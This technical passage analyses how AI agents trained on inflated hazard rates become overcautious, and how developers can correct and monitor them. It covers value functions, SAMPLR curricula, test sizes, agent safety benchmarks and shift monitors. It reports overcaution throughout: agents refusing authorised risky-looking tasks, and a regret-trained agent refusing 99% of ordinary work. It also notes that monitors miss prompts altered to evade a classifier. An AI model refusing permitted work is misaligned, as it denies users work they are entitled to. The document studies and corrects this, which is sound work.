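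A developer can correct a danger prior in the same gradual way. They can first add perhaps half the constant, then label a sample of the agent's actions and re-estimate the base rate before adding more. The sample should include work that the old version would have stopped. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that 39.4% to 57.9% of safety monitors' alarms were raised on safe runs, and cautions that the safe runs a monitor accepts may not resemble those it wrongly rejects.

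Thresholds also need to be corrected when the policy changes. In *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026), a threshold calibrated under one control policy is valid only for that policy, so each update adds a margin for how far the new policy's scores could differ from the old one's. This requires a known limit on the difference, which developers of language-model agents don't have, so they have to measure again after each change.

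## Correcting agents whose policy contains the danger estimate

The calculations for long tasks need a danger score that software can read and change, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning may not have one. The hazard rate in training affects the agent's policy and value function, but neither is a probability of danger, so the arithmetic that corrects a classifier can give badly wrong results when applied to them.

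### Why a value is not a probability

Suppose that going ahead earns 1 if an action is safe and loses 100 if it is a hazard, and that stopping earns 0. If p is the probability of a hazard, going ahead is worth

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 100 = 1 − 101p

With no further evidence, the expected value is −19.2 at the training base rate of 20% and +0.90 at the real rate of 0.1%. When danger is certain, it is −100 at both rates.

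| Likelihood ratio of the evidence | Value of going ahead, learned at 20% | Value of going ahead at 0.1% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.5 | 0.99 | 2.5 |
| 1 | −19.2 | 0.90 | 20 |
| 5 | −55 | 0.50 | 56 |
| 20 | −83 | −0.98 | 82 |
| 1,000 | −99.6 | −49.5 | 50 |
| 100,000 | −100 | −99 | 1 |
| Danger certain | −100 | −100 | 0 |

A correction of −5.52 would fix a classifier's log-odds in every row where doubt remains, but the correction the values need rises from 2.5 to 82 and then falls to zero, so no single constant corrects them all.

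An agent can still act well on wrong values if it ranks going ahead and stopping correctly. Adding 71 to the value of going ahead would correct the ranking in this example, because 71 corresponds to a raw danger score of 0.71, the right cut-off here. This works only if every hazard does the same amount of harm.

| Loss from a missed hazard | Constant that gives the right decisions | Value of going ahead into certain danger, after adding 71 |
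|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 | +61 |
| 100 | 71 | −29 |
| 1,000 | 199 | −929 |
| 10,000 | 243 | −9,929 |

With a constant of 71 added, the agent goes ahead even when it is certain to lose 10, and it is still too cautious about hazards that would lose it 1,000. If the developer instead tunes the constant on those hazards, the agent also goes ahead when it is certain to lose 100.

Changing the policy's action probabilities directly is no safer, because the effect can depend on a training setting unrelated to how common hazards are. Some reinforcement learning methods reward an agent for keeping its choices partly random. The log-odds of going ahead then equal the difference in value divided by this setting, called the temperature. At a temperature of 1, adding 5.52 in favor of going ahead changes the log-odds in the neutral case from −19.2 to −13.7, and the agent still practically never goes ahead.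 At a temperature of 20, adding the same constant makes it go ahead in 63% of cases where danger is certain.

### Policies that learned to stop by imitation

Logit adjustment can work on an agent that learned by imitating demonstrations. Suppose the developers know which training cases are hazards and write demonstrations that stop in exactly those cases. An agent trained on these demonstrations with log-loss learns to stop with a probability equal to the probability of a hazard, given what it can see. Its log-odds of stopping are therefore its log-odds of danger, and adding −5.52 corrects them.

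*Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) derives this dependence with Bayes' rule. When something hidden affects the demonstrator's choices, an imitator's behavior depends on how common each hidden state is and how likely the observation is in each state. Wang and Yang (2026), in *A Recipe for Physical Action Model Training*, describe the same effect in robots whose inputs look the same in situations that the demonstrator treats differently. Changing the mix of those situations changes the best possible imitation, even if the demonstrator acts as before in each one.

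The correction would be a mistake if the demonstrator knew no more than the agent. For example, an engineer who doesn't know whether there is a hazard might stop whenever the evidence is at least ten times as likely with a hazard as without one. This engineer makes the same choice on the same evidence however many hazards the training set contains. An ideal imitator would therefore learn the right rule from enriched data, and adding the correction of −5.52 would make it reckless. Before correcting an imitated policy, a developer has to find out what the people or programs that produced the demonstrations could see.

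Reweighting the training data can also fail if the weights depend only on what the agent observes. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) gives a route-choice example in which the wind picks up at deployment. There, a class of methods for shifted data returns the same policy as plain imitation, because these methods change only how much each observation counts, while the error is in what the imitator chooses given an observation. Weights based on the hidden label, such as counting each hazard as 1/200 of a case, avoid this problem because they change what the agent learns to do on the same evidence.

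Even a correct imitated policy needs a threshold, because labels that mark hazards don't show how bad each kind of mistake is. When the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 20, the corrected probability of stopping is 2%. An agent that samples its actions from these probabilities would go ahead 98% of the time, although going ahead is worth −0.98 on average. It should instead stop whenever its probability of stopping exceeds about 1%.

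Prediction loss is a poor measure of whether the correction has worked. Wang and Yang calculate a case in which a fixed policy's loss falls by 0.065 nats on a new mix of situations while its mismatch with the demonstrator grows by 0.042. The loss falls only because the demonstrator's actions are easier to predict in the new mix. Rare hazards make this effect much larger. An agent that always assigns a 20% probability to stopping has a loss of 0.50 nats on uninformative enriched data, the lowest possible. On natural-frequency data, its loss falls to 0.22 even though its base rate is now wrong and the lowest possible loss is 0.008.

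### What a developer would have to store

A learned value can't be corrected after training because it combines the chance of harm and the amount of harm in a single number. For example, a value of −83 could come from an 83% chance of losing 100, in which case it should become −0.98 at the real base rate, or from a certain loss of 83, in which case it shouldn't change.

For each decision, the developer needs a danger estimate, the action's value if there is a hazard, and its value if there isn't. Jiang and colleagues write the true value this way, as an average over the possible hidden settings, each weighted by its probability given everything the agent has seen. If −100 and +1 are stored separately, software can insert the right probability for the deployment. Developers usually know which training tasks contain hazards, so they could train a value function with a separate output for each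 case.

But those stored values also depend on what the agent does later. Suppose it first reads a configuration file, which doesn't affect its reward, and then decides whether to migrate a database. If the overcautious agent always stops before the migration, reading the file has a value of 0 in a safe task, where it should lead to a reward of 1. It also has a value of 0 in a hazardous task, because the later stop prevents the harm. Weighting these two values by the correct base rate still gives 0. The values become useful only once the agent's later decision has changed. In a short task, a developer can correct the last decision and work backwards through the earlier ones, but in a long task, retraining the agent is probably easier.

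When the agent can check for a hazard before acting, an inflated danger prior can cause needless checks instead of needless stops. Suppose a check always reveals whether there is a hazard but subtracts 0.2 from the value of the outcome. At the learned base rate of 20%, checking and then acting on the answer is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, more than either stopping or going ahead. At the real rate of 0.1%, it is worth 0.80, less than the 0.90 from going ahead without checking. The check is worthwhile at the learned rate if it subtracts less than 0.8, but at the real rate only if it subtracts less than 0.1. If the agent will stop whatever the answer, the check is worth −0.2.

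In a simulation by Simchowitz and colleagues, the prior affected which checks an agent made. The agent chose ten times among 20 actions in one of 16 possible worlds. Four of the actions never gave much reward but could quickly reveal which world it was in. Thompson sampling, a method that draws one possible world from its current beliefs and takes the best action for that world, never tried those four. A method that looked one step ahead tried them first and, with the correct prior, collected much more reward than any version of Thompson sampling. With a prior that made all 16 worlds equally likely, it was equally likely to start with any of the four informative actions, although one of them would almost always have revealed the world.

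### How much reward a wrong prior can lose

The limit that Simchowitz and colleagues prove on the reward lost to a wrong prior takes this form for Thompson sampling:

lost reward ≤ 2 × H² × total variation × B

H is the number of steps, and B is the largest possible gap between the average rewards of the best and worst actions at a step. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities the two priors assign to the same event. For base rates of 20% and 0.1%, it is 0.199.

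The bound contains H² because the proof multiplies by the number of steps, H, twice. Averaged over the histories the agent might see, the wrong prior changes the agent's choice at each step with probability at most twice the total variation. Over H steps, the probability that the agent's path differs at all is therefore at most 2H times the total variation. A different path can lose at most B at each step, or BH in total, so the expected loss is at most 2BH² times the total variation.

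With ten steps and B set to 1, the limit is 2 × 100 × 0.199, or about 40. An agent can lose at most 10 in ten such steps, so the result guarantees nothing before correction. The limit falls below the largest possible loss when the total variation is under 5% for ten steps, or under 0.5% for 100 steps.

Even after a good correction, the guarantee is weak for rare, serious hazards. Suppose the agent's base rate is now 0.2% and the true rate is 0.1%. The limit on its loss falls to 0.2 times B, only 2% of the most it could lose. But with B at 100, as in the example, that limit is 20, twice what ten safe actions would earn. To guarantee a loss of less than 1, the developer would have to know the base rate to within 0.005 percentage points.

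The limit can't be improved much in general. Simchowitz and colleagues show that the loss can reach about a quarter of the limit for the least favorable priors, although their proof requires long tasks, many possible actions and a very small difference between the priors. A real agent may lose far less. The result also doesn't cover an agent that stops at a fixed threshold.

A more practical calculation is available for an agent whose weights no longer change. *In-Context Pure Exploration in Continuous Decision Spaces* (2026) treats a controller that is trained under one prior, then frozen and deployed under another. Its success in each kind of environment stays the same, so its average success changes only because each kind now occurs with a different probability. Suppose an agent goes ahead with 10% of safe actions and 2% of hazards. If it earns an average of 0.1 per safe action and loses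 an average of 2 per hazard, it earns 0.098 per action at the real base rate. The best rule would earn at least 0.90. A developer can therefore calculate how much there is to gain from a correction without running the agent on natural-frequency data.

### Training on outcomes at their true frequency

Since a finished value function is hard to correct, it makes sense to correct the rewards during training instead. The simplest way is to sample hazards at their real frequency from the start, but then the agent encounters hardly any of them.

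A developer can keep the extra hazards and correct for them with weights. *FIRE* (2022) uses this method to plan where a computer network with rare failures should move its services and keep backups. It makes failures more common in training, then weights each one so that it counts only as much as its true frequency warrants. In the agent example, the same weighting brings the average reward for going ahead without evidence to the correct 0.90. However, histories full of warning signs come almost entirely from hazardous tasks, so they too count for 1/200, and the agent learns little from each one even though it practises on them often.

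Jiang and colleagues avoid this with SAMPLR, short for sample-matched prioritized level replay. They studied curricula, which choose training environments according to how much the agent can learn from them. Their example is a car that must learn to drive on ice, which is rare and hard to see in advance. A curriculum should include enough ice for the car to master it, but the car may then overestimate how common ice is and drive too slowly in good weather. Training with ice only as often as it really occurs prevents this, but the car may never learn to handle ice.

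A shifted curriculum doesn't change the best policy if the agent's history already settles the hidden facts and the curriculum includes everything that can occur in deployment. For example, an agent that has read the database's address doesn't need to know how often databases are live, just as a car that can see the ice doesn't need to know how often roads are icy. The shift matters only where the agent remains uncertain, and only if it is large enough to change which action is best. In the example, going ahead and stopping are equally good at a base rate of about 1%, so training at 20% favors stopping even though going ahead is better in deployment.

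An agent can meet the first condition without learning anything useful by recognising its training tasks. In *DRED*, Garcin, Doran and colleagues (2024) trained agents on 200 levels of each of 16 video games. A simple classifier could identify which level an agent was in from its internal activity 49% of the time. If an agent recognises a staged hazard in this way, the training base rate hardly affects what it does there. Tests on the same tasks could then make its prior look fine, but they would be poor evidence of how it will behave in tasks it has never seen.

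SAMPLR changes what happens after each action in training:

1. The curriculum picks an environment, with as many hazards as it likes, and the agent acts in it and builds up a history.
2. At each step, a belief model works out how likely each hidden state is, given that history and the true frequencies.
3. The trainer draws a fresh hidden state from those probabilities, in place of the real one.
4. The trainer applies the agent's action in the redrawn state and uses the resulting reward and next state to update the policy.

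Suppose a fifth of the training tasks involve a live database. When the agent has seen no clues, the trainer redraws the database as live once in 1,000 times, so going ahead earns 0.90 on average. When the clues have a likelihood ratio of 1,000, the redrawn database is live about half the time, and going ahead earns about −50 on average. The agent often practices with alarming histories and still learns the right value for each one.

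When hazards are this rare, a single draw gives a noisy estimate of the action's expected reward, because the action earns 1 in 999 of every 1,000 neutral cases and loses 100 in the other. A developer could run the action against both a live database and a test copy, then weight the two rewards by their probabilities. This would double the number of runs but remove that source of noise.

Jiang and colleagues prove that if training reaches equilibrium, the resulting policy is close to the best possible for histories from every environment that can occur, including rare ones. Sampling at the true frequencies guarantees this only on average, so a policy could still do very badly in a rare situation. Real training may stop short of equilibrium, so the proof gives a reason to try the method but doesn't guarantee safety.

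### The fruit and driving experiments

In the first experiment, an agent had to get through up to eight rooms, kicking open locked doors, and then eat either an apple or a banana. Only one fruit was right in each level, and the agent had no way to tell which. The apple was right in 70% of levels, but the reward for choosing correctly was 3 for the apple and 10 for the banana. Always choosing the banana would therefore earn more on average (3.0) than always choosing the apple (2.1).

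After 200 million training steps, agents trained on randomly drawn levels earned a reward of only about 1.0, because they struggled to reach the last room. The ordinary curriculum did worst because it kept changing how often the apple was correct, exploiting the agent's latest preference, so the agent never settled on a fruit. When the curriculum could choose the rooms but had to leave the apple correct 70% of the time, the agent learned to choose the banana and solved levels with more rooms. SAMPLR is identical to this fix here, because the hidden fruit affects nothing until the final reward.

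The harm was greatest when the true frequency was close to the point where both fruits were equally good, at about 77% apples. It shrank when the apple was right in 50% or 30% of levels, because a small shift could no longer change which fruit was the better choice.

The driving experiment is closer to the case of a danger prior. Agents raced on tracks where any section could have invisible black ice, which made braking and accelerating impossible. On average about 6% of sections were icy, but the rate varied from track to track, so an agent could learn how icy the track was as it drove. After 5 million steps of training, Jiang and colleagues tested the agents on copies of Formula 1 tracks. The table gives the average return over ten runs, with its standard error.

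| Ice in the test | Random tracks | Ordinary curriculum | Curriculum with ice at its true rate | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual mix, about 6% | 581 ± 23 | 543 ± 21 | 618 ± 6 | 616 ± 6 |
| 20% | 332 ± 63 | 323 ± 60 | 363 ± 15 | 393 ± 13 |
| 40% | 95 ± 41 | 43 ± 38 | 75 ± 39 | 195 ± 11 |
| 60% | −76 ± 24 | −115 ± 12 | −79 ± 25 | −1 ± 17 |
| 80% | −131 ± 11 | −151 ± 6 | −139 ± 9 | −111 ± 7 |

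Under usual conditions, SAMPLR did as well as the curriculum that kept ice at its true rate. It did better when there was much more ice, and the advantage was statistically significant at ice rates of 40%, 60% and 80%.

The ordinary curriculum gave its agents too little ice, so the experiment doesn't demonstrate overcaution. The agents erred in the opposite direction. The curriculum favored environments where the agent seemed to be missing the most reward, and an agent could miss more reward on tracks without ice. Its agents therefore met less ice than those trained on random tracks, and they did worst in every row.

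The SAMPLR results are more relevant. The SAMPLR agents met more ice per section driven than any others, yet their return under usual conditions was only 2 points below that of agents that met ice at its true rate. So extra practice with a hazard doesn't have to make an agent overcautious, at least when the trainer redraws the outcomes correctly.

Redrawing them correctly was easy in this case because Jiang and colleagues knew the true distribution of ice and could calculate the exact probabilities after each section. For example, an agent that had found ice on 2 of the first 10 sections should expect it on 11.5% of the rest. They also had a second simulator that they could set to the same physical state as the first. For a coding agent, a developer can often copy a database or a file system and restore it later. It is much harder to redraw what a user meant by "clean up the old branches"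 in a way that fits the conversation so far. If the developer assumes the wrong base rate, the agent will learn that rate thoroughly.

### Later work

SAMPLR assumes that the curriculum will keep including everything that can occur in deployment. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) dispute this in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*. A curriculum that selects situations with the largest missed reward can end up containing only situations the agent can't tell apart, where it will always miss some reward and has nothing left to learn.

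One test of the training method ReMiDi was a game with 64 levers, only one of them correct. The game sometimes showed the agent which lever was correct, and rewards were ten times as large when it didn't. The usual curriculum trained the agent almost entirely on the hidden version, where it could only guess, and the agent then failed even when the answer was visible. ReMiDi trains on the hidden version first, then removes every environment that looks the same to the agent and trains on the rest. An agent trained this way solved the visible version perfectly. The researchers designed these tests to provoke the failure, and say that it has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks.

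ReMiDi leaves a danger prior uncorrected because, where the agent can't distinguish two cases, it keeps the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, whatever the real frequencies are. In the database example, going ahead into a hazard gives a regret of 100 and stopping a safe action gives a regret of 1. Worst-case regret is smallest when the agent goes ahead in only one of every 101 neutral cases. An agent trained perfectly towards this goal would therefore refuse 99% of ordinary work that gave no evidence either way, even if developers had added no hazards by hand.

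Other researchers keep the training distribution realistic without assuming they know it. Garcin and colleagues train a generative model on a limited sample of real levels and use it to produce more of the same kind. On new levels of a navigation task, their agents earned 1.2 times as much reward as those trained with the next best method. This method would help less with rare hazards, since a model trained on ten real hazards can't produce many distinct new ones.

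*GACL* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) more simply replaced some of the curriculum's tasks with real ones, at a fixed rate. Without the real tasks, success fell from 81.9% to 76.4% for a wheeled robot and from 79.2% to 74.1% for a four-legged one. These robots needed relevant practice more than a base rate, and mixing in real tasks corrects a base rate only slowly as their share grows. If half of the example agent's tasks came from real use and half from enriched data, 10% of actions would still be hazards, and going ahead without evidence would be worth −9.2. At least 95.5% of the data would have to come from real use before the agent learned to go ahead.

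None of this work tested language-model agents or measured needless stops, so we can only infer how well these methods would correct an overcautious agent.

### The four corrections for these policies

Adjusting scores by a constant suits a policy that learned to stop by imitating demonstrators who knew which cases were hazards, but not one that learned from rewards. Many language-model agents learn first from demonstrations and then from rewards, so their log-odds of stopping may be partly danger estimates and partly preferences. A developer can test this by giving the agent equally strong evidence of a minor hazard and a serious one. If the log-odds of stopping are much higher for the serious one, they also reflect how serious the hazard is, and the constant adjustment doesn't apply.

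Changing the threshold is somewhat safer. If the agent exposes its values and all hazards are about equally harmful, lowering the threshold for going ahead from 0 to −71 gives the right decisions. If hazards differ in harm, each level needs its own threshold, and the agent needs information other than the value to identify the level. The new threshold also leaves the rest of the policy unchanged, so the agent may still plan its earlier steps around a stop that will no longer happen.

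Further training at natural frequency is the best of the four, because it can change the agent's value estimates, its later behavior and the value of checking all at once. It is harder than late fine-tuning of a classifier, since an agent that always stops never learns what reward it would have received by going ahead. The developer has to make it go ahead sometimes, in a simulator where mistakes do no damage. For ordinary work, a few hundred tries should be enough for the agent to learn that going ahead is worthwhile. Cases where the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 20 are more difficult. Only 2% of them are hazards, so there is a 14% chance that nothing goes wrong in 100 tries and the agent learns to go ahead when it shouldn't. Weighting stored hazards, or redrawing outcomes as SAMPLR does, reduces this risk. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) also points out that the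 value function has to follow a moving target when the mix of environments and the policy change at the same time, so it seems wise to change the hazard rate in stages and let the value estimates settle after each.

Stating the base rate in the prompt is the least certain correction. Training at only one hazard rate gives an agent no incentive to learn how such a statement should affect its actions, even if it can explain the statement perfectly well. A developer could create that incentive by varying the stated rate between training tasks and drawing outcomes at that rate. Jiang and colleagues note that a shifted curriculum causes no such problem for goals that the agent can observe, and a truthful statement would make the base rate observable in the same way. The developer could then use high rates in most of the training and state the real rate in deployment. This looks promising for language-model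 agents, but it has to be done during training, so it can't correct a finished policy.

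## Checking the correction before and after release

Because missed hazards are easy to overlook, a developer who has corrected an agent has to go looking for them. A sensible order is:

1. Run the old and the corrected agent on the same natural-frequency actions and count needless stops.
2. Run both on a separate hazard-rich set that neither has trained on, and count misses for each type of hazard.
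3. Run both through whole tasks that come in matched pairs, one safe and one dangerous.
4. Release the corrected agent to a small share of users, keep the old one ready, and monitor.

The first two steps need different data. A sample of 10,000 natural actions contains about 10 hazards, and an agent that catches all 10 could still have a miss rate as high as 26%. A hazard-rich set has enough hazards, but its safe cases usually resemble hazards, so they are a poor measure of how often the agent interrupts ordinary work. The developer can combine the false-alarm rate from the natural sample with the miss rate from the hazard-rich set, using the real base rate to weight them.

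### How many hazards a test needs

Suppose an agent catches every one of n hazards. The usual upper limit on its true miss rate, m, is the rate at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05

Showing a miss rate below 5% takes at least 59 hazards. At 1 hazard per 1,000 actions, natural traffic would contain that many in about 60,000 actions, and someone would have to find them. Showing a rate below 1% takes about 300 hazards, or about 300,000 natural actions.

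Requiring no misses also fails many good agents. The larger tests in the table allow a few misses and still show a miss rate below 5%.

| Misses allowed | Hazards needed | Chance that an agent with a true miss rate of 2% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 44% |
| 2 | 124 | 55% |
| 4 | 181 | 70% |

Sets of real hazards are usually smaller than this. Claude Code's permission system missed 9 of 52 real cases, or 17%, which is compatible with a true rate of about 9% to 30%. In 100,000 actions with 100 hazards, it would miss 9 to 30, for a total loss of 900 to 3,000 if each miss counts as 100. The uncertainty in its false-alarm rate matters much less, because the loss from needless stops would be between 290 and 540. Adding a few dozen real hazards to the test set would therefore help the developer more than adding thousands of safe actions.

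Small samples can also make false alarms look rarer than they are. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) reports no false alarms from one monitor in 40 test streams, but the true rate could still be as high as 8.8%, by a slightly stricter calculation than the one above.

Testing the same hazard again adds less information than testing a new one. When Asif and colleagues ran each setup in the BLINDSPOT benchmark several times, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 3% of setups on a single run and 8% at least once in five runs. If every setup had been equally likely to produce a failure, the second figure would have been 14%. The failures cluster in certain setups, so testing six hazards ten times each is much weaker than testing sixty hazards once each.

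### Results for each type of hazard

The overall miss rate can be low even if the agent now ignores one type of hazard. Suppose a test includes 20 hazards of each of ten types and the agent misses 10 of the 200. The overall miss rate is 5%, but if all 10 misses are data leaks, the agent misses half the leaks in the test. Weighting the types by their real frequency can make the problem even harder to see. If leaks are 2% of real hazards, ignoring every leak adds only two percentage points to the overall miss rate.

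Twenty cases are enough to expose a hazard type that the agent ignores completely, but catching all 20 shows only that the miss rate is below about 14%. Showing a rate below 5% for each of ten types takes 59 hazards per type, or 590 in total, with none missed. If the true rate were 5% for every type, at least one type would still have about a 40% chance of passing by luck. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 104 hazards per type. Few developers will have that many, so they should concentrate on the types that do the most harm and those that training overrepresented most, because the correction lowers their scores furthest.

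Some new misses are acceptable, because weak signs of danger no longer justify stopping when hazards are as rare as the real base rate. A reviewer therefore has to read each case where only the corrected agent missed the hazard and judge how strong the visible evidence was.

### Matched pairs

In a matched pair, two tasks differ only in the fact that makes an action unsafe. For example, a user asks an agent to delete five old branches. In one task, the main branch already contains all the work in them. In the other, one branch holds a colleague's only copy of a week's work. An agent that does the same thing in both tasks either can't tell them apart or is too cautious (if it stops) or reckless (if it goes ahead). Only an agent that deletes the branches in the first task and stops in the second has used the fact that differs between them.

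Pairs of safe and dangerous tasks also show whether a base-rate correction could help. Suppose the safe task gets a raw danger score of 0.5 and the dangerous one 0.9. If the agent applies a 1% cut-off to these raw scores, it stops in both tasks. With the corrected raw cut-off of 0.71, it stops only in the dangerous one. If both tasks score 0.9, no cut-off can separate them.

The prior should hardly matter when the deciding fact is clear. If the agent reads something 1,000 times as likely in a safe task as in a dangerous one, even a learned base rate of 20% leaves only a 0.025% chance of a hazard. An agent that still stops has some other problem, such as reacting to the word "delete".

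*AgentBoundary*, a benchmark from September 2026, extends this idea to groups of four tasks that share the same tools and workflow. The tasks vary separately in how risky they look and whether the agent has permission. The two most useful tasks are the authorised one that looks risky and the unauthorised one that looks routine. The researchers tested 14 models and three agent frameworks on 1,000 such groups, and automated judges scored the actions and the resulting state of the simulated environment.

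| Agent | Completed risky-looking authorised tasks | Safe on routine-looking unauthorised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| GPT-5.5 in the OpenClaw framework | 36.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.9% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro in DeepSeek's framework | 45.6% | 94.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B Uncensored | 90.2% | 66.4% |

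In 16 of the 17 configurations, the most common way to fail a pair was to handle the unauthorised task safely but fail the authorised one. Some of these failures may be ordinary incompetence, but many probably are not, because the uncensored Qwen model completed more than twice as many authorised tasks as the standard one. If we count every failed authorised task as a false alarm, the two models have similar sensitivity (d′ is 1.6 for the standard model and 1.7 for the uncensored one) and differ almost entirely in their criterion.

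A developer who measured only task completion could easily choose a correction that makes the model less safe. The researchers had a second language model rewrite GPT-5.5's reasoning before each action. Without special training, this rewriter raised completion of authorised tasks from 28.7% to 46.7% but cut safety on unauthorised tasks from 99.5% to 87.6%. A rewriter trained on corrected examples raised completion to 57.8% and kept safety on unauthorised tasks at 99.5%. But GPT-5.5's average safety across all four kinds of task still fell by 3.9 points, so it must have become less safe on at least one of the other three.

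The results depend on the judges. Human and automated helpfulness scores were within one point of each other in 91.0% of comparisons, but that is a loose standard on a scale from 0 to 3 where 2 is a pass.

Asif and colleagues tested longer interactions in BLINDSPOT, also from September 2026. A simulated user pursued a goal over many turns and changed tactics in response to the agent. The benchmark combines 22 attack families with 35 scenarios, and each attack has a "safe twin" in which policy permits the action.

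| Model | Unsafe outcomes under attack | Safe twins completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4% | 74% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 85% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 58% | 62% |

Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly safer than Llama-3.3-70B but failed to complete about a quarter of the permitted tasks. Mistral Large 3 did badly on both safety and task completion, and changing the threshold could improve one only by making the other worse.

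One-turn tests would have missed most of GPT-4o's failures. Its unsafe rate was 5% when the interaction ended after one turn, 11% after four, 17% after eight and 22% at full length. Claude Opus 4.6's unsafe rate was 1% when the simulated user ignored its replies and rose to 4% when the user adapted to them. Tests of a corrected agent therefore need to run whole tasks, including ones where someone argues with its refusals.

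Many of the dangers in these benchmarks come from users with bad intentions or from planted text. An agent can handle those well and still delete a colleague's work after a well-meant but vague request, so a developer also needs to write pairs about accidents.

### Following the base rate without labels

After release, the base rate can change as users bring new work. Online label-shift estimation updates it after every action, where the one-time methods process a whole batch. A simple version is

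new base rate = (1 − a) × old base rate + a × corrected score of the latest action

The corrected score uses the current base rate. The small number a sets how quickly old actions lose weight in the estimate. At a = 0.001, the estimate reflects roughly the last 1,000 actions. A larger a makes the estimate respond faster to changes but also makes it noisier.

Hu and Barria (2025), in *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors*, credit Wu and colleagues (2021) with the first work on this problem. Hu and Barria's method is a streaming form of expectation-maximization that also updates a prior over the class shares as data arrive. On the CIFAR100 and ImageNet image datasets, its estimates were up to 12% closer to the true shares than those of earlier methods, measured by KL divergence. They also show mathematically that faster convergence makes the estimate less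 precise.

Alsulaimawi tracked a rarer class. When its true share jumped from 3% to 12%, the estimate caught up after about 30 to 50 cases. In a test on mammography data where the rare class was four times rarer than in training, the method's F1 score was 0.68, compared with 0.61 for black-box shift estimation.

These settings would not suit an agent with a base rate of 0.1%. A single alarming action could raise the estimate by two percentage points, 20 times the base rate. Alsulaimawi's method also gives a 40% weight to the share of recent cases whose likelihood ratio is above 1. If 5% of safe actions had such a ratio, this term alone would keep the estimate at 2% or more.

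In *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026) estimate each class's share from the classifier's most confident predictions, then update the estimates after each remaining prediction, in order of confidence. This method outperformed expectation-maximization on the small image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10. But it needs a full batch to sort, and if none of the most confident predictions is a hazard, the estimated hazard share starts at zero and can never rise.

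As with the one-time estimates, the main obstacle is that unlabelled traffic provides little information about rare hazards. Suppose the base rate triples from 0.1% to 0.3%. A classifier with Claude Code's error rates would then raise alarms on 0.65% of actions instead of 0.48%. Detecting that change with 90% probability, and a 5% risk of a false signal, takes about 17,000 actions. About 50 of those actions would be hazardous, and the classifier would miss 8 or 9 of them. A rise in the false-alarm rate from 0.40% to 0.57% would produce the same increase in alarms.

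If people check every alarm, detecting the same change takes fewer than 5,000 actions and only about 30 checks.

### When hazards start to look different

The online methods also assume label shift, which fails if new hazards look different from the old ones. Suppose a new payment tool adds hazards that occur in 0.2% of actions and that the classifier detects only 20% of the time. The total base rate rises from 0.1% to 0.3%, but the alarm share rises only to 0.52%, and the matrix-inversion formula gives a base rate of 0.15%. Entering the correct 0.3% wouldn't fix the agent, because the classifier still wouldn't recognise evidence of the new hazards.

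Alsulaimawi measured this effect by adding noise to the inputs. Small changes did little damage, but the F1 score on the mammography data fell from 0.82 to 0.61 with moderate noise and below 0.35 with heavy noise.

A developer can instead monitor the danger scores for any change. Leong compared each classifier's last 100 or 200 scores with a fixed sample from before the change, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The tests covered four safety classifiers and five kinds of change, including paraphrased harmful prompts and real jailbreaks. In 86.8% of 800 runs, the monitor raised an alarm after the change began and raised none on a matching stream without the change. With the 100-score window, the average delay was 39.7 prompts. Every changed stream eventually triggered an alarm, so the other 13.2% of runs failed because an alarm came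 before the change or on the unchanged stream.

These results come from an easy version of the problem, in which the prompts went from all harmless to nearly all harmful and their wording changed as well. When Leong mixed changed prompts into the stream at a constant rate, the monitor detected them in at least 80% of trials only once they made up about 20% of traffic. In a simulation, a cumulative-sum test, which adds up small deviations until they reach a limit, detected them at 4% of traffic after about 930 prompts, but 4% is still 40 times the example's base rate.

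Varied but harmless traffic also set off the monitor, raising its false-alarm rate from 4.3% to 23.4% on a mixture of chat, code and creative writing. The rate fell to 2.6% once Leong recalibrated the monitor on representative traffic. The cumulative-sum test gave inconsistent results here, with its false-alarm rate rising to 100% in one run and barely changing in another.

In the most worrying result, Leong took 22 prompts that had been altered so that one classifier scored them as safe, and that classifier's own monitor missed them in 38 of 40 runs. A monitor that sees only danger scores can't detect a hazard that the model misclassifies as ordinary work. To catch such hazards, a developer needs incident reports and people who review a random sample of actions that raised no alarm.

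The old agent can make this review more efficient. Suppose it stopped 8.5% of safe actions and missed 6.6% of hazards, and the corrected agent stops 0.4% and misses 17% (the rates for Claude Code's fast pass and full system). If the developer logs every action that the corrected agent allows but the old one would have stopped, 100,000 actions produce about 8,100 entries, including 10 new misses. Reviewers who sample from this log find new misses about 12 times as often as reviewers who sample from all actions. If the correction only adds a constant to the score, the log contains every new miss.

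### Criteria for reversing the correction

The developer should write the criteria before release, when nobody yet has a stake in keeping the new version. A higher base rate doesn't always require a reversal. If reviewed alarms show that familiar hazards have become three times as common, the developer only has to change the constant from −5.52 to −4.42, or the raw cut-off from 0.71 to 0.45.

Reversing the correction makes sense when the old agent would do less harm overall. With the error rates above, the correction reduces harm by 0.081 per safe action and adds 10.4 per hazard, so it is worthwhile if fewer than about 1 in 130 actions (0.77%) are hazards. If the plausible range for the base rate comes to include 0.8%, the developer should go back to the old version and measure again. If a miss counts as 1,000 instead of 100, the limit drops to 0.08%, which is below the example's real base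 rate, and the developer shouldn't release this correction.

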